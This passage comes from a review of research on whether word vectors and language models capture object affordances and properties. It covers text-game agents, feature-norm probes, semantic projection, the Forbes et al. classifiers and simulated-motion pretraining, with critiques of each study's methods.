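The lists of admissible commands also make ConceptNet look worse than it is. They can leave out synonyms such as "shut door", as well as sensible actions that the game's writer never thought of. When a volunteer judged the commands for three Jericho games, 59% to 72% were valid at least in general, but only 15% to 19% suited the scene. Many of the others involved things that weren't there, because the program treated every noun as an object within reach, even one mentioned only in conversation.

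### Commands from a language model

Yao, Rao and colleagues had already tried generating commands based on the scene. They built their system, CALM, by further training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on transcripts from ClubFloyd, a group that meets regularly to play text games together. The full collection has 426 transcripts covering 590 games, but they left out the transcripts of the 28 Jericho games used in the test.

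At each turn, CALM reads the current description, the previous one and the command between them, and proposes 30 commands. A second program chooses among them. Like Fulda and colleagues' program, it learns Q-values, but it computes them from the text with a neural network instead of looking them up in a table.

CALM averaged 9.4% of the maximum score, while a program with handwritten rules averaged 5.6%. Two other programs, which used Jericho's own lists of admissible commands, averaged 10.8% and 13.0%, but CALM beat both on 8 of the 28 games. Yao and colleagues think CALM benefited from leaving out commands that the game accepts but no human would type, such as "throw egg at sword".

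They also tested a simpler version that is closer to an affordance list. It combines verbs from the transcripts with the nouns in the scene, ignoring the rest of the description, and ranks the results by how often players typed such word sequences. This version scored 5.5%. In one *Zork I* scene, the player is in a living room with a large rug and a door that appears nailed shut. The simpler version produced commands to open the door and knock on it, while GPT-2's commands included "move rug", which uncovers a trap door. GPT-2 could also form commands such as "unlock case with key", so its higher score isn't due to context alone.

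GPT-2 without the extra training produced nothing the parser could read. This is weak evidence about its knowledge of rugs and doors, because it had never learned to write game commands. A model trained only on the transcripts, without GPT-2's original training on general text, scored 6.8%. When the second program picked at random from CALM's 30 proposals, the score fell to 1.8%. The final score therefore always depends on both the quality of the proposed commands and how well the program has learned to choose among them.

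### Playing with hashed text

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, asked how much the learning program relies on the meaning of the text. They trained it on 12 Jericho games and gave it the list of admissible commands in every scene. In one version, they replaced each description and command with a fixed random vector chosen using a hash of the text, which would make the game nearly unplayable for a person. "Open trap", for example, might become 0x16bb.

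At the end of training, the program with normal text averaged 21% of the maximum score, and the one with hashed text averaged 25%. Hashing lowered the final score on only one game, *Zork I*, and nearly doubled it on *Pentari*. A third version, which received readable commands but only the name of the current location, averaged 12%. The program evidently needed to distinguish scenes but not to process their meaning, since it could memorise which hashed commands had earned points after which hashed scene descriptions.

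Yao and colleagues blame the experimental setup. The program trains and is scored on the same game, so it can succeed by memorising, and the list of admissible commands keeps the options few enough to memorise. That list also contains much of the affordance knowledge that such games are supposed to test. For example, if "unlock box" is on the list, there must be a locked box nearby. Even a program that cannot read the commands benefits, because it never wastes a turn on a nonsensical command such as "eat troll with egg".

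Word meaning did matter when a program moved to a new game. Yao and colleagues trained another version to predict a command from the descriptions before and after it. They then kept the part that reads the text and retrained the rest on *Zork III*. After 10,000 steps, this version scored about 1 point out of 7. Programs trained from scratch scored about 0.4 after 100,000 steps, and the hashed version scored about 0.3 after 10,000. The result comes from a single pair of closely related games, but it suggests that tests on unfamiliar games would measure understanding better than final scores on familiar ones.

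The 2017 experiment is less open to this objection than most. Fulda and colleagues' program also hashed the scenes, but it had no list of admissible commands. The affordance query had to narrow the choice of commands, as the game's own list did here, so the improvement over the baseline does measure something about the affordance lists.

### Current language models

Today's language models can play these games without a separate learning program. In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on 122 games. They told the models to reply with one short phrase per turn and suggested typing "help" when stuck, but didn't give them a list of commands.

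The best models did well on the computer-generated games, with top averages of 100% on TextWorld's cooking games and 83% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. On the 54 games from Jericho, the top average was 13.4%. Cui and colleagues stopped every game after 100 steps, but a player who knows the solutions can collect 57% of the points in that many steps. The models did not do well on *Zork I* either, although some had very likely seen transcripts of it in training.

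The most common failure on ALFWorld involves an affordance that depends on the player's state. The player can hold only one object at a time, and the game replies that nothing happens if the player tries to pick up a second. Even the best models often picked up the wrong object first and then failed to put it down. They treated an apple as something a person can pick up, even when the player's hands were full. On *Zork I*, some models typed commands that made no sense in the scene, or tried to use objects they had left in another room.

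In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested models on 25 games from Infocom, the company behind *Zork*. They allowed 500 steps and let the models return to any earlier point in the game. They measured progress by story milestones instead of points, so their percentages are not comparable with those for Jericho. The best model, GPT-5, got 37.8% of the way through on average and finished none of the games. With the official hint booklets in the prompt, it reached 70.0% and finished five.

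Phan and colleagues trace many failures to long histories, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. Models wrongly treated an item as picked up, or failed to recall where they had dropped one. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down, though they only had to reverse the directions they had taken up. The hints probably helped models mainly to decide what to do next, but some concern affordances directly. Players learn from the hints for the dam in *Zork I* that they can turn a bolt, but only with the wrench.

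Neither study compared the same model with and without an affordance filter, so they don't directly show whether these models still need one. The models' scores on the generated games suggest that they can usually produce a workable action for an object. A list of typical verbs would not help a model track where it left the matchbook. A list of the actions possible in the current scene might help more, at least in ALFWorld. Both studies date from 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

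Filters are still useful when a program has to search through many actions, and a language model can now supply the filter. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) used a language model this way for a simulated robot arm that moves blocks on a table. The model first selects the actions that are possible in the current state, then predicts the results of only those actions. The search had fewer branches and earned higher rewards than one that predicted the results of every action.

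In a separate test with three blocks, Khetarpal and colleagues used a perfect simulator for the predictions and varied only the accuracy of the filter. Even with perfect predictions, the program could not consider actions that the filter had removed, and a poor filter led to what they call catastrophic failures, especially when the program had little time to search.

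## Object properties and functions read from word vectors

A game score depends on the game and the learning program as well as the word vectors. A more direct test is to ask people what they know about a knife or a chest, then see whether a classifier can predict their answers from the word's vector.

### Feature norms

Psychologists publish *feature norms*, which are lists of the properties that people give for everyday objects. *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?* (Lucy and Gauthier, 2017) uses two of the largest sets. McRae and colleagues published one in 2005, based on answers from 725 people. It covers 541 nouns and 2,526 properties, and includes a property only if at least five people named it for the same object. The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) in Cambridge published the other in 2014. It covers 638 nouns and 2,725 properties, and only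 two people had to name a property for it to be included.

The CSLB norms sort properties into five types: visual ("is curved"), other perceptual ("is juicy"), functional ("is eaten"), taxonomic ("is a tool") and encyclopaedic ("is found on farms"). Like the affordance vector, the functional type includes both things people do to an object, such as hitting it, and things the object does itself, such as diving.

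People who are asked to list an object's properties leave out much of what they know. *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (Sommerauer and Fokkens, 2018) points out that the CSLB participants called a falcon a bird but didn't mention that it is an animal. A researcher who treats every unlisted property as false will therefore train the classifier with "falcon" labelled as not an animal. These omissions also lower the score of a classifier that is correct. Suppose the nouns include 20 animals and people mentioned "is an animal" for only 12 of them. A perfect classifier would label all 20 as animals, but 8 of those labels would be counted as errors, giving an F1 of 24/32, or 0.75.

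In *Feature2Vec*, Derby, Miller and Devereux (2019) gave each property its own vector, trained to lie near the GloVe vectors of the nouns that have it. For a new noun with K listed properties, they took the K nearest property vectors and checked how many were on the list. The overlap was 44% for the CSLB norms and 35% for McRae's, but many of the properties that weren't on the list were reasonable. For "door", which isn't among the CSLB nouns, the top ten properties included being made of wood, being heavy and having a handle, but none mentioned opening. This may reflect the norms more than the vector for "door", because the method can only choose from properties that people listed for other objects.

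### Predicting the listed properties

In an early comparison of property types, *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?* (Rubinstein et al., 2015) found, according to Derby and colleagues, that word vectors predict taxonomic properties more accurately than attributes. For example, it is easier to read from the vector for "apple" that an apple is a fruit than that it is red or round.

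Lucy and Gauthier asked whether perceptual properties in particular caused the difficulty. They fitted a separate logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as the linear probe described earlier, for every property with at least five nouns. This left 775 properties in the CSLB norms. If a property was not listed for a noun, they treated the noun as a negative example, so the falcon problem applies in full.

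Lucy and Gauthier penalised large weights to keep the classifiers from fitting the few positive examples by chance. They chose the strength of the penalty for each property by leaving out one noun at a time and predicting whether it had the property. However, the F1 scores they report, which they call "feature fit", seem to come from the classifier's answers for the same nouns it was fitted on, so they are best read as a measure of fit and not of accuracy on new objects.

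A pilot study on the McRae norms suggested that functional and taxonomic properties would score higher than perceptual ones. This prediction was then tested on the CSLB norms with three sets of vectors. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the median F1 scores, in percentage points.

| Vectors | Training text | Words of text | Advantage of functional and taxonomic properties |
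|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Common Crawl (web pages) | 840 billion | 7.7 to 24.0 |
| word2vec | Google News | 100 billion | 7.1 to 20.6 |
| GloVe | Wikipedia and Gigaword (newswire) | 6 billion | −1.3 to 15.7 |

The prediction held for the two larger collections of text, but with the smallest, functional properties scored far lower on average than perceptual ones. Lucy and Gauthier don't explain the exception. Encyclopaedias and news agencies rarely report that people wear hats or chop onions, so it might take a very large collection to mention such everyday actions often enough. Functional properties therefore don't score higher than perceptual ones in all word vectors.

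Scores also varied widely within each type. With the Common Crawl vectors, "is eaten", "does chop" and "does shelter" scored above 50%, but "is carried" and "is roasted" scored below it. Carrying is as clear an affordance as any in the norms, and a game player needs it constantly. Among the perceptual properties, "is hard" and "is juicy" scored above 50%, while "is curved" and "is chewy" did not.

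Properties that were hard to read from word2vec were usually also hard to read from the Common Crawl vectors (the scores correlated at r = 0.83), although the two were trained on different texts. Lucy and Gauthier suggest that text may lack certain information, or that people may not have listed certain properties consistently, which would lower the score for any vectors. They could not separate these explanations with norms of this size.

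### Checking the negative examples

To address the falcon problem, Sommerauer and Fokkens started from CSLB properties with at least 20 nouns and inferred more labels. For example, a bird must be an animal, and food almost certainly has no wheels. They also asked crowd workers whether a property applied to a noun, with the options "yes", "mostly", "possibly" and "no", and discarded the "possibly" cases. Many of the nouns for this task were close neighbours of known positive examples. For wheels, they searched near "car", "sledge" and "ship" to find things that resemble wheeled vehicles but have no wheels.

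The study used word2vec vectors trained on Google News and two classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network with one hidden layer. Each noun was tested with a classifier trained on all the others. For comparison, a similarity baseline averaged the vectors of the positive examples and labeled only the words nearest that average as positive. A classifier that beats this baseline has presumably found something more specific than general resemblance.

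The table gives F1 scores for the logistic regression. The network's scores were within 0.03 of these except for "yellow", where it scored 0.64. The "always yes" column, calculated from the counts, gives the score for answering "yes" every time.

| Property | Positive / negative examples | Always "yes" | Similarity | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
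| dangerous | 177 / 104 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| kills | 101 / 69 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| black | 42 / 89 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| red | 29 / 80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens predicted that a classifier would succeed for properties that affect how a thing interacts with the world, and fail for colours and materials. The results for cooking, danger, red and yellow fit this prediction, but the contrast is smaller when they are compared with the "always yes" column. F1 is higher when positive examples are common, and they are much more common for "dangerous" than for "yellow". For "kills", the classifier's F1 is only 0.08 higher than that of always answering yes. The classifiers for red and yellow also had fewer than 30 positive examples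 to learn from.

The results for "black" and "made of wood" contradicted the prediction. Sommerauer and Fokkens attribute this to how they added negative examples. Many of the things not made of wood were animals and foods, so a classifier that could tell furniture from food would do well without information about wood. Many of the black things were animals, which allows a similar shortcut. The crowd-sourced labels alone are better balanced, and on those "dangerous" still scored 0.86 and "kills" 0.82.

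The similarity method was a rather weak baseline. It gave a noun a "yes" only if the noun was among the words nearest to the average, at most 1,000 out of a vocabulary of 3 million. "Oven" could easily fall outside that group for cooking and still be much closer to the average than "giraffe". A classifier that used only the distance from the average would have been a better comparison, and Sommerauer and Fokkens planned to try one.

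The individual answers are more persuasive than the scores. The classifiers correctly labelled a unicycle and an ambulance as having wheels and a sled as not having them, and they labelled a rhinoceros dangerous and a zebra harmless. They also labelled cocaine dangerous. Most of the positive examples were weapons, and cocaine's vector is far from theirs, so resemblance to a weapon doesn't easily explain that label.

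The classifiers did badly on words with two senses. Sommerauer and Fokkens trained them on words that are only foods or only animals, then tested them on a set that included words like "chicken" and "rabbit". The score for "is an animal" was 0.88, but for "is food" it was 0.36. The classifiers labelled words whose main sense was the animal as animals but not as food. People can both feed a chicken and roast it, so this error would miss what a chicken affords as food.

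### Use and appearance

These studies rest on the plausible idea that functions should be easier to read from word vectors than colours if people write more often about what they do with things than about how things look. But many functional properties also belong to tight groups of similar objects, so a classifier can predict the function by recognising the group.

Sommerauer and Fokkens also ran their classifiers on the original CSLB labels. Using these labels, they measured the average cosine similarity among the nouns with each property, which the table below shows next to the neural network's F1.

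| Property | CSLB type | Similarity of the nouns | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| is played | functional | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| has a beak | part | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| is eaten | functional | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| is worn | functional | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| does protect | functional | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| is dangerous | encyclopaedic | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| is brown | visual | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| is heavy | other perceptual | 0.15 | 0.21 |

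The network scores as well on "has a beak" as on "is eaten", because nearly everything with a beak is a bird. It scores only slightly better on "does protect" than on "is brown", probably because helmets, fences and umbrellas have little else in common. Across all the properties, the rank correlation between the similarity of the nouns a property applies to and the network's score was 0.59. But "dangerous" scores much higher than "brown" even though they apply to equally varied groups, so something besides group membership must be involved. The low score for "heavy" matters for affordances in Gibson's sense, because judging whether a person can lift something requires some idea of its weight.

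Ratings avoid the problem of unlisted properties, because every word gets a rating for every property. In *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, Utsumi (2018) used ratings of 535 words on 65 attributes that Binder and colleagues had chosen to match functional divisions of the brain. He trained a linear map and a small neural network to predict all 65 ratings from a word's vector, and tested them on each word after training on the other 534. To check whether the results depended on the kind of vector, he built six sets of vectors, using skip-gram word2vec, GloVe and a compressed PMI table on each of two text collections.

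The best combination, word2vec with the neural network, reached an average rank correlation of 0.63 between predicted and actual ratings. Correlations mostly exceeded 0.7 for causal, social, cognitive and attention-related attributes. Attributes of the senses, movement, space and time were generally harder to predict. These include the motor attributes, such as the involvement of the arms or legs, which are the closest in the set to affordances, so the result counts somewhat against the idea that vectors are good at capturing what people do with things. Shape, texture, pattern and sound were about as predictable as the abstract attributes, so the results also don't support a simple division in which vectors capture use well and appearance poorly.

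The ratings measure how much an attribute matters to a concept, but often not which value it has. A high colour rating for "banana" means that colour is important to bananas, not that they are yellow. Utsumi names this as a limitation. In Derby and colleagues' results, the ten properties nearest to "dragon" include both "is big" and "is small", so the vector evidently reflects that size is relevant to dragons but not what size they are.

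The same caution applies to newer work. Carter, Keller and Hoffman (2025), in *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*, predicted shape very well and brightness only modestly. Their shape ratings measured how relevant shape is to a noun. They also gave BERT, a transformer model, phrases such as "the brightness of charcoal", but adding these phrases did not improve the predictions.

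### Semantic projection

Asking for a position on a scale gets at the value itself. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, built such scales from pairs of opposites. For size, they took three words for each end and averaged the nine possible differences between them. As with the affordance vector, the average of the differences is just the difference of the averages:

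size = (large + big + huge)/3 − (small + little + tiny)/3

The dot product of this line with the vector for "horse" gives the horse's position on the scale. This is the same operation as the forest − tree projection. The method doesn't train a classifier, so there are no labels to memorise. The result depends only on the six words and the vectors.

The study tested 52 combinations of scale and category, drawn from 17 scales, including size, danger, speed, cost and wetness, and nine categories, such as animals, clothing, sports and cities. About 25 people rated the members of a category on each scale. With GloVe vectors, the median correlation between projected positions and average ratings was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 combinations exceeded 0.5. The projection put two members of a category in the same order as people did 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Correlations ranged from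 −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender, although people's own ratings were fairly consistent across the 52 combinations.

Both ends of the line are necessary. When Grand and colleagues projected words onto the average of "large", "big" and "huge" alone, or onto the other end alone, the median correlation across all the scales fell to 0.06. The projection also works on less obvious cases than whales and mice. In their 2018 preprint, *Semantic Projection*, Grand and colleagues removed the ten most extreme members from each category in the 31 combinations with significant results. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50, but people also agreed less about the remaining members.

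Danger could be read from the word vectors in every category tested, which agrees with Sommerauer and Fokkens' result. Size, a perceptual property, could be read for animals and mythical creatures.

### Why big − small failed in 2017

Fulda and colleagues found the vector big − small useless for identifying objects that a player can handle. Five years later, a line between the vectors for nearly the same words ordered animals roughly correctly by size. The results could differ because of the averaging, the word vectors or the question being tested.

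Averaging over several words probably helps, because it cancels some of the peculiarities of individual words. The preprint compared each of the nine lines on a scale with the average of the other eight and found a mean cosine similarity of only 0.53. For lines from different scales, it was about 0.10. So a single pair such as "big" and "small" points only roughly in the direction of size, and much of the rest of the line reflects other uses of the two words, such as "big deal" and "big business".

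The studies also used different vectors. Fulda and colleagues used word2vec trained on Wikipedia, and Grand and colleagues used GloVe trained on about 42 billion words of web text. This could explain some of the difference in results, especially since Lucy and Gauthier also got their odd result for functions with the smallest collection of text.

The difference in what the two studies compared seems more important. Grand and colleagues compared animals with animals. Whatever all animal vectors have in common adds the same amount to every position on the scale, so it cannot affect the order. Fulda and colleagues compared lamps with canyons and forests, so differences between kinds of thing remain in the result. The meaning of "big" and "small" also depends on the kind of thing described. People write about small mountains and big spiders, so how often a noun appears with each adjective is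 a poor guide to its size in metres.

A game player needs to know which objects can be picked up, and even a perfect size scale would get some of them wrong. A flame is small but nobody can pick it up, and a small bolt may be firmly attached to a dam. The success criteria differed as well. A method that orders 65% of pairs correctly has clearly captured some information, but a program that used it to choose one object from a scene would often choose badly.

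None of this has been tested directly. Projecting the nouns from Fulda and colleagues' games onto the averaged size scale, using both sets of vectors, would be a sufficient test. Still, the 2022 results rule out the simplest explanation for the failure, that the difference between "big" and "small" contains no information about size.

### Describing objects by their verbs

Lam and colleagues described each object only by the verbs that people apply to it, using the 70 verb dimensions discussed earlier. They then asked how much of people's general knowledge of objects this description predicts, whereas the usual question is whether vectors contain functions.

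The human data for the comparison came from 1.5 million judgments in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. From these choices, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues had derived a model that gives each of 1,854 objects a position on 49 dimensions. The researchers did not specify the dimensions in advance, but people who looked at the objects that scored high on each could name most of the dimensions, for example as "animal", "container" or "made of metal".

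Lam and colleagues predicted each of these dimensions as a weighted sum of the verb dimensions. They did not allow negative weights, so a prediction could rest only on verbs that apply to an object. On average, five of the 70 verb dimensions carried 80% of the weight. The correlations below are for objects not used to fit the weights.

| Dimension | Type | Correlation | Highest-ranked verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
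| animal | category | 0.84 | kill, spot, hunt |
| food | category | 0.82 | serve, eat, cook |
| made of metal | structure | 0.67 | fit, invent, manufacture |
| tool | category | 0.61 | wield, grab, hold |
| can tie | function | 0.57 | fasten, tighten, unfasten |
| flammable | function | 0.48 | light, extinguish, ignite |
| round | appearance | 0.44 | grow, cultivate, pick |
| container | function | 0.40 | empty, fill, carry |
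| degree of red | appearance | 0.18 | place, call, add |

Appearance is generally the hardest to predict, as the idea about use implies. But categories are easier to predict than functions, even though the whole description consists of verbs. "Container" has exactly the right verbs and still reaches only 0.40. The verbs for "round" explain its score, because many round things are fruits and vegetables, which people grow and pick. Lam and colleagues suggest that appearance is predictable when it coincides with a category, and harder to predict when the objects that share it come from many categories. Beaks and helmets showed the same pattern in the CSLB norms.

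Lam and colleagues conclude that knowledge of interactions accounts for a large part of how people mentally represent objects. The correlations show only that what people write about doing with objects lines up well with how they sort those objects. People may think about actions when they choose the odd one out, or they may just notice that two of the objects are animals and the third is a hammer, and the verbs for animals happen to differ from the verbs for hammers. Lam and colleagues say that further experiments would be necessary, such as showing people the objects that score high on a verb dimension and asking what one can do with them.

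The study shows that text contains enough information about verbs and their objects to recover much of this human knowledge, but not that a system trained on text will extract it. Lam and colleagues chose in advance to count only the verbs that act on a noun, and ordinary GloVe vectors predicted the same human dimensions less well. A transformer might learn to track verbs and their objects without this being built in, but only tests on its activations can establish that.

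## Inferring properties from actions with trained classifiers

If someone plugs in her robot, we can infer that it runs on electricity. Forbes and colleagues tested whether vectors learned from text contain enough information for such inferences. They trained classifiers on two sets of fixed word vectors and on the activations of two language models from 2018, BERT and ELMo. Like BERT, ELMo computes a word's vector from the sentence it appears in, although ELMo is not a transformer.

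The study covers three kinds of pairs. Object–property pairs match "accordion" with "is squishy", and object–affordance pairs match "boots" with "wear". Affordance–property pairs match "plug in" with "requires electricity", without naming an object. Text offers little direct evidence for this last kind, because people rarely state inferences that every reader can make. As Forbes and colleagues point out, nobody writes that their house must be bigger than they are because they can walk into it.

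### How the pairs got their labels

For the first dataset, crowd workers saw only the names of objects. Three workers judged each of the 25,700 combinations of 514 objects and 50 properties, and a label counted only if at least two of them agreed. Because workers judged every combination, no property is marked false merely because nobody thought of it. The training set has 411 of the objects, and the test set has the other 103.

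The second dataset consists of 1,024 objects in 220 photographs. A photograph can show details that an object's name doesn't specify, such as whether a bottle is a glass one for drinks or a plastic one for shampoo. Workers judged the same 50 properties for each pictured object and chose verbs for it. The three most popular verbs became the correct answers. For wrong answers, Forbes and colleagues drew three verbs at random from the ones nobody had chosen. This method also has the falcon problem, because if no worker chose "carry" for a bowl, the random draw could label it as wrong.

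The objects fall into 80 categories, 16 of which appear only in the test set. These 16 include sheep, zebras, trucks, hot dogs and chairs. The training set includes similar categories, such as cows, giraffes, buses, sandwiches and couches, so a classifier can get many of the test objects right by recognising what kind of thing they are.

Forbes and colleagues paired affordances with properties through shared objects instead of having people judge each pair directly, so a verb goes with whatever properties its objects have. If workers chose "wash" for both a bowl and a truck, "is used for transportation" would be correct for "wash" with the truck and incorrect with the bowl, but the classifier's input doesn't identify the object. The labels also include many properties that an action doesn't imply. If workers chose "feed" for an elephant, "feed" would go with "is heavy", although people also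 feed canaries. A classifier that had learned only sound inferences, such as the one about plugging in, would miss many of the pairs labeled correct.

### The classifier

For each pair, the classifier computes a number between 0 and 1:

ŷ = σ(W₂ · a(W₁ · r + b₁) + b₂)

The input r is the two word vectors placed end to end. W₁ and b₁ produce a hidden layer of weighted sums, the nonlinear function a transforms these sums, and W₂ and b₂ combine the results into one score. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the label, plus a penalty for large weights.

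The hidden layer is necessary because the task depends on how the verb and property combine. A linear probe on the same input could only add a score for the verb to a score for the property, so it would rank the 50 properties in the same order for every verb. If it ranked electricity above petrol for "plug in", it would also do so for "refuel".

ELMo and BERT need whole sentences, so a program turned each object-property pair into one, such as "An accordion is squishy." For ELMo, the classifier received the last layer's vectors for the two words. For BERT, it received a single vector for the sentence. Many of the sentences are odd because most properties don't apply to most objects. A classifier trained on these activations could succeed partly by detecting how odd a sentence is, which fixed word vectors cannot reflect.

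Forbes and colleagues published two sets of results for BERT. In the conference version, they kept the model frozen and trained only the classifier, as they did for ELMo and the word vectors. In the August 2019 revision, they trained all of BERT on the task (*fine-tuning*). Only the frozen version is a probe in the strict sense. Fine-tuning changes the activations, so its results reflect both what BERT learned in pretraining and what it learned from the task's labels.

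### Results

The table gives micro F1 for the pictured objects. The "usual label" baseline always predicts the most common training label for the property or, in the object–affordance task, for the verb.

| Method | Object–property | Object–affordance | Affordance–property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Usual label | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| GloVe | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| ELMo | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
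| BERT, frozen | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Human expert | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Frozen BERT did no better than GloVe on any of the three links, so its lead in the revised paper comes from fine-tuning. Its activations may still contain more than GloVe's vectors. The classifier received only one vector per sentence, the sum of the last four layers, and another layer or token might have worked better.

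Fine-tuning on the affordance–property pairs was also fragile. In the notes to their code, Forbes and colleagues explain that they stopped after one pass through the training data because BERT overfitted from the second pass on and its F1 fell to 0.0. The score of 0.37 may therefore reflect the small and inconsistent set of labels as much as it reflects BERT.

### Matching verbs to objects

The usual-label baseline scores 0.82 without using any information about the object, so the high object–affordance scores alone don't show that word vectors contain nearly everything people know about what to do with an object.

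A classifier can do well here by learning which verbs are popular, because of how Forbes and colleagues chose the wrong answers. The correct verbs are ones that many people would pick for everyday things, while the wrong ones come at random from a list of 504 that includes "curtsy", "vote" and "panhandle", which hardly anyone would pick for anything. GloVe scores 0.04 above the baseline and fine-tuned BERT 0.06, and only those gains have to involve the object. The affordance vector had the same weakness, since part of each verb's rank was a bonus that didn't depend on the noun.

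The human expert scored 0.80, slightly below the verb-frequency baseline. The expert had to guess which verbs other people had thought of first, without seeing the photographs or the training labels, so the score does not show how much people know about the objects. Many of the supposed errors may have been sensible verbs outside the top three.

A harder test would use other objects' correct verbs as wrong answers, such as "drive" for the sheep and "shear" for the truck. Every verb would then be popular, so telling right answers from wrong ones would require knowledge of the object.

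### How far ahead were people?

For affordance–property pairs, fine-tuned BERT is close to the human expert in micro F1, at 0.37 to 0.40. The expert is far ahead in macro F1, with 0.65 against BERT's 0.36 when averaged over the verbs. Averaged over the properties, the expert scored 0.67 and BERT 0.25, just below the coin flip's 0.26. Forbes and colleagues rely on the macro scores when they say that people do about twice as well as the best model.

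The size of the human sample makes this comparison doubtful. The expert judged just 50 pairs per task, or about one for each of the 50 properties. Here is an invented result that gives the expert's micro F1:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Correct "yes" | 4 |
| Wrong "yes" | 8 |
| Missed | 4 |
| Correct "no" | 34 |

Micro F1 is 8/(8 + 8 + 4), or 0.40. If each pair involves a different property, four properties get an F1 of 1 and the twelve with errors get 0. For the other 34, the formula gives 0/0, because there were no positives to find and the expert predicted none. Macro F1 is then 0.76 if we count these cases as perfect scores, and 0.25 if we leave them out.

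The first rule would explain why the expert's macro scores are so much higher than the micro score. It would hardly have helped the models, because Forbes and colleagues scored them on the full test set, where nearly every property applies to something. We can tell because the usual-label baseline, which answers "no" for most properties, had a macro F1 of 0.05 over the properties. If many properties had no correct pairs, the rule would have given it many perfect scores.

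The micro score isn't precise either. If the expert in the example had found two of the four missed pairs, the score would have been 0.55. People are probably better than BERT at inferring properties from actions, but 50 pairs are too few to measure by how much.

### Only what is written down?

Forbes and colleagues conclude that these models "still only learn associations that are explicitly written down". People write about driving trucks, so the models learn to associate trucks with driving. But people seldom write down both an action and the property it implies, because one would be redundant.

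The low affordance–property scores fit this account, but the labels could also explain them. If the same verb goes with different properties for different objects, both models and people will score badly, as the expert did on micro F1.

The object–property scores are harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Presumably nobody has written that a zebra doesn't require gasoline, but a classifier can still get this right because the vector for "zebra" is close to the vectors for other animals, none of which require it. On the first dataset, fine-tuned BERT scored 0.74 on unfamiliar objects, compared with 0.67 for the expert. The classifiers may rely on associations in text, but they can use them to infer facts that the text doesn't state.

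Goel, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *How Pre-trained Word Representations Capture Commonsense Physical Comparisons*, found something similar when they trained probes to compare two objects, for example by size. The probes also worked for objects that weren't in the training data, because they placed all the objects in one consistent order, which makes it possible to compare pairs that no text has compared. They were much more accurate than baselines that had memorised that certain words are usually the larger of the two. However, the probes link objects to a property and don't involve actions.

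Forbes and colleagues also counted how often each verb and property occurs in about a trillion words of web text, and found no correlation between this frequency and how well BERT handled the verb or property. From this they predicted that "only new designs—not more data" would enable models to reason about physical things.

The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. It comes from comparing common and rare words within one trained model, and a word can be common without often appearing near the properties it implies. "Open" is one of the most common verbs in English, but few sentences that contain it mention hinges. To find out how more data affects the results, researchers would have to train the same model on more text.

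### Learning from simulated motion

If text leaves out physical facts, a system might learn them by watching objects move. In *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations*, Merullo, Eickhoff and colleagues (2022) tried this with a small transformer that processed no language. They used a video-game engine to simulate 39 objects, including balls, bowls, books and bottles, one at a time in an empty room. Each object got a single random push or throw. The program then recorded the object's position 60 times a second until it stopped or four seconds had passed.

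Each position consisted of nine points: the object's centre and the eight corners of an imaginary box around it. The transformer received the first part of the recording and learned to predict the next 8 to 16 positions. This training used no affordance labels. Merullo and colleagues then froze the transformer and trained a linear probe for each of six affordances on the transformer's averaged activations. They tested the probes on objects not used in training.

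They compared four networks. The first received only the positions, the second also received pictures of the object from six sides, and the third was a conventional vision system trained on videos of the same scenes. The fourth had the same design as the first but kept its random starting weights. The table gives probe accuracy in percent, and guessing would give 50.

| Affordance | Random weights | Positions | Positions and pictures | Video |
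|---|---|---|---|---|
| slide | 61.2 | 59.2 | 63.7 | 59.6 |
| roll | 66.3 | 66.5 | 69.0 | 56.0 |
| stack | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.7 | 58.0 |
| contain | 59.3 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 58.2 |
| grasp by wrapping the hand around | 63.4 | 67.2 | 66.3 | 62.9 |
| bounce | 76.0 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 73.9 |

Merullo and colleagues emphasise that the network learned about stacking and containing although nothing in the simulation is ever stacked or filled. This is a reasonable reading for containing, where training on positions raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. But the gain was only 1.3 points for stacking, and there was no real difference for sliding and rolling.

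The network with random weights does so well because much of the information is already in its input. The box around a coin is flat and the box around a ball is a cube, and a random network preserves enough of this difference for a probe to detect. The untrained network also beat the trained video system on all six affordances, so most of the advantage over video comes from receiving exact coordinates, and the comparison is weak evidence about the value of physical experience. Forbes and colleagues didn't test BERT with random weights, which would have shown how much of BERT's score came from its training text.

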